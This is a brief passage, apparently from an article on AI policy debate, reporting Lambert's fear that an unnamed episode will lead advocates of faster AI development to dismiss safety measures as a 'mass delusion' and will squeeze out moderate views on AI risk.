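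Lambert is less hopeful about the episode's effect on the debate. He expects more people who want faster AI development to dismiss every safety measure as the product of a "mass delusion", and he thinks there is now little room for people who take AI's risks seriously but don't expect extinction.
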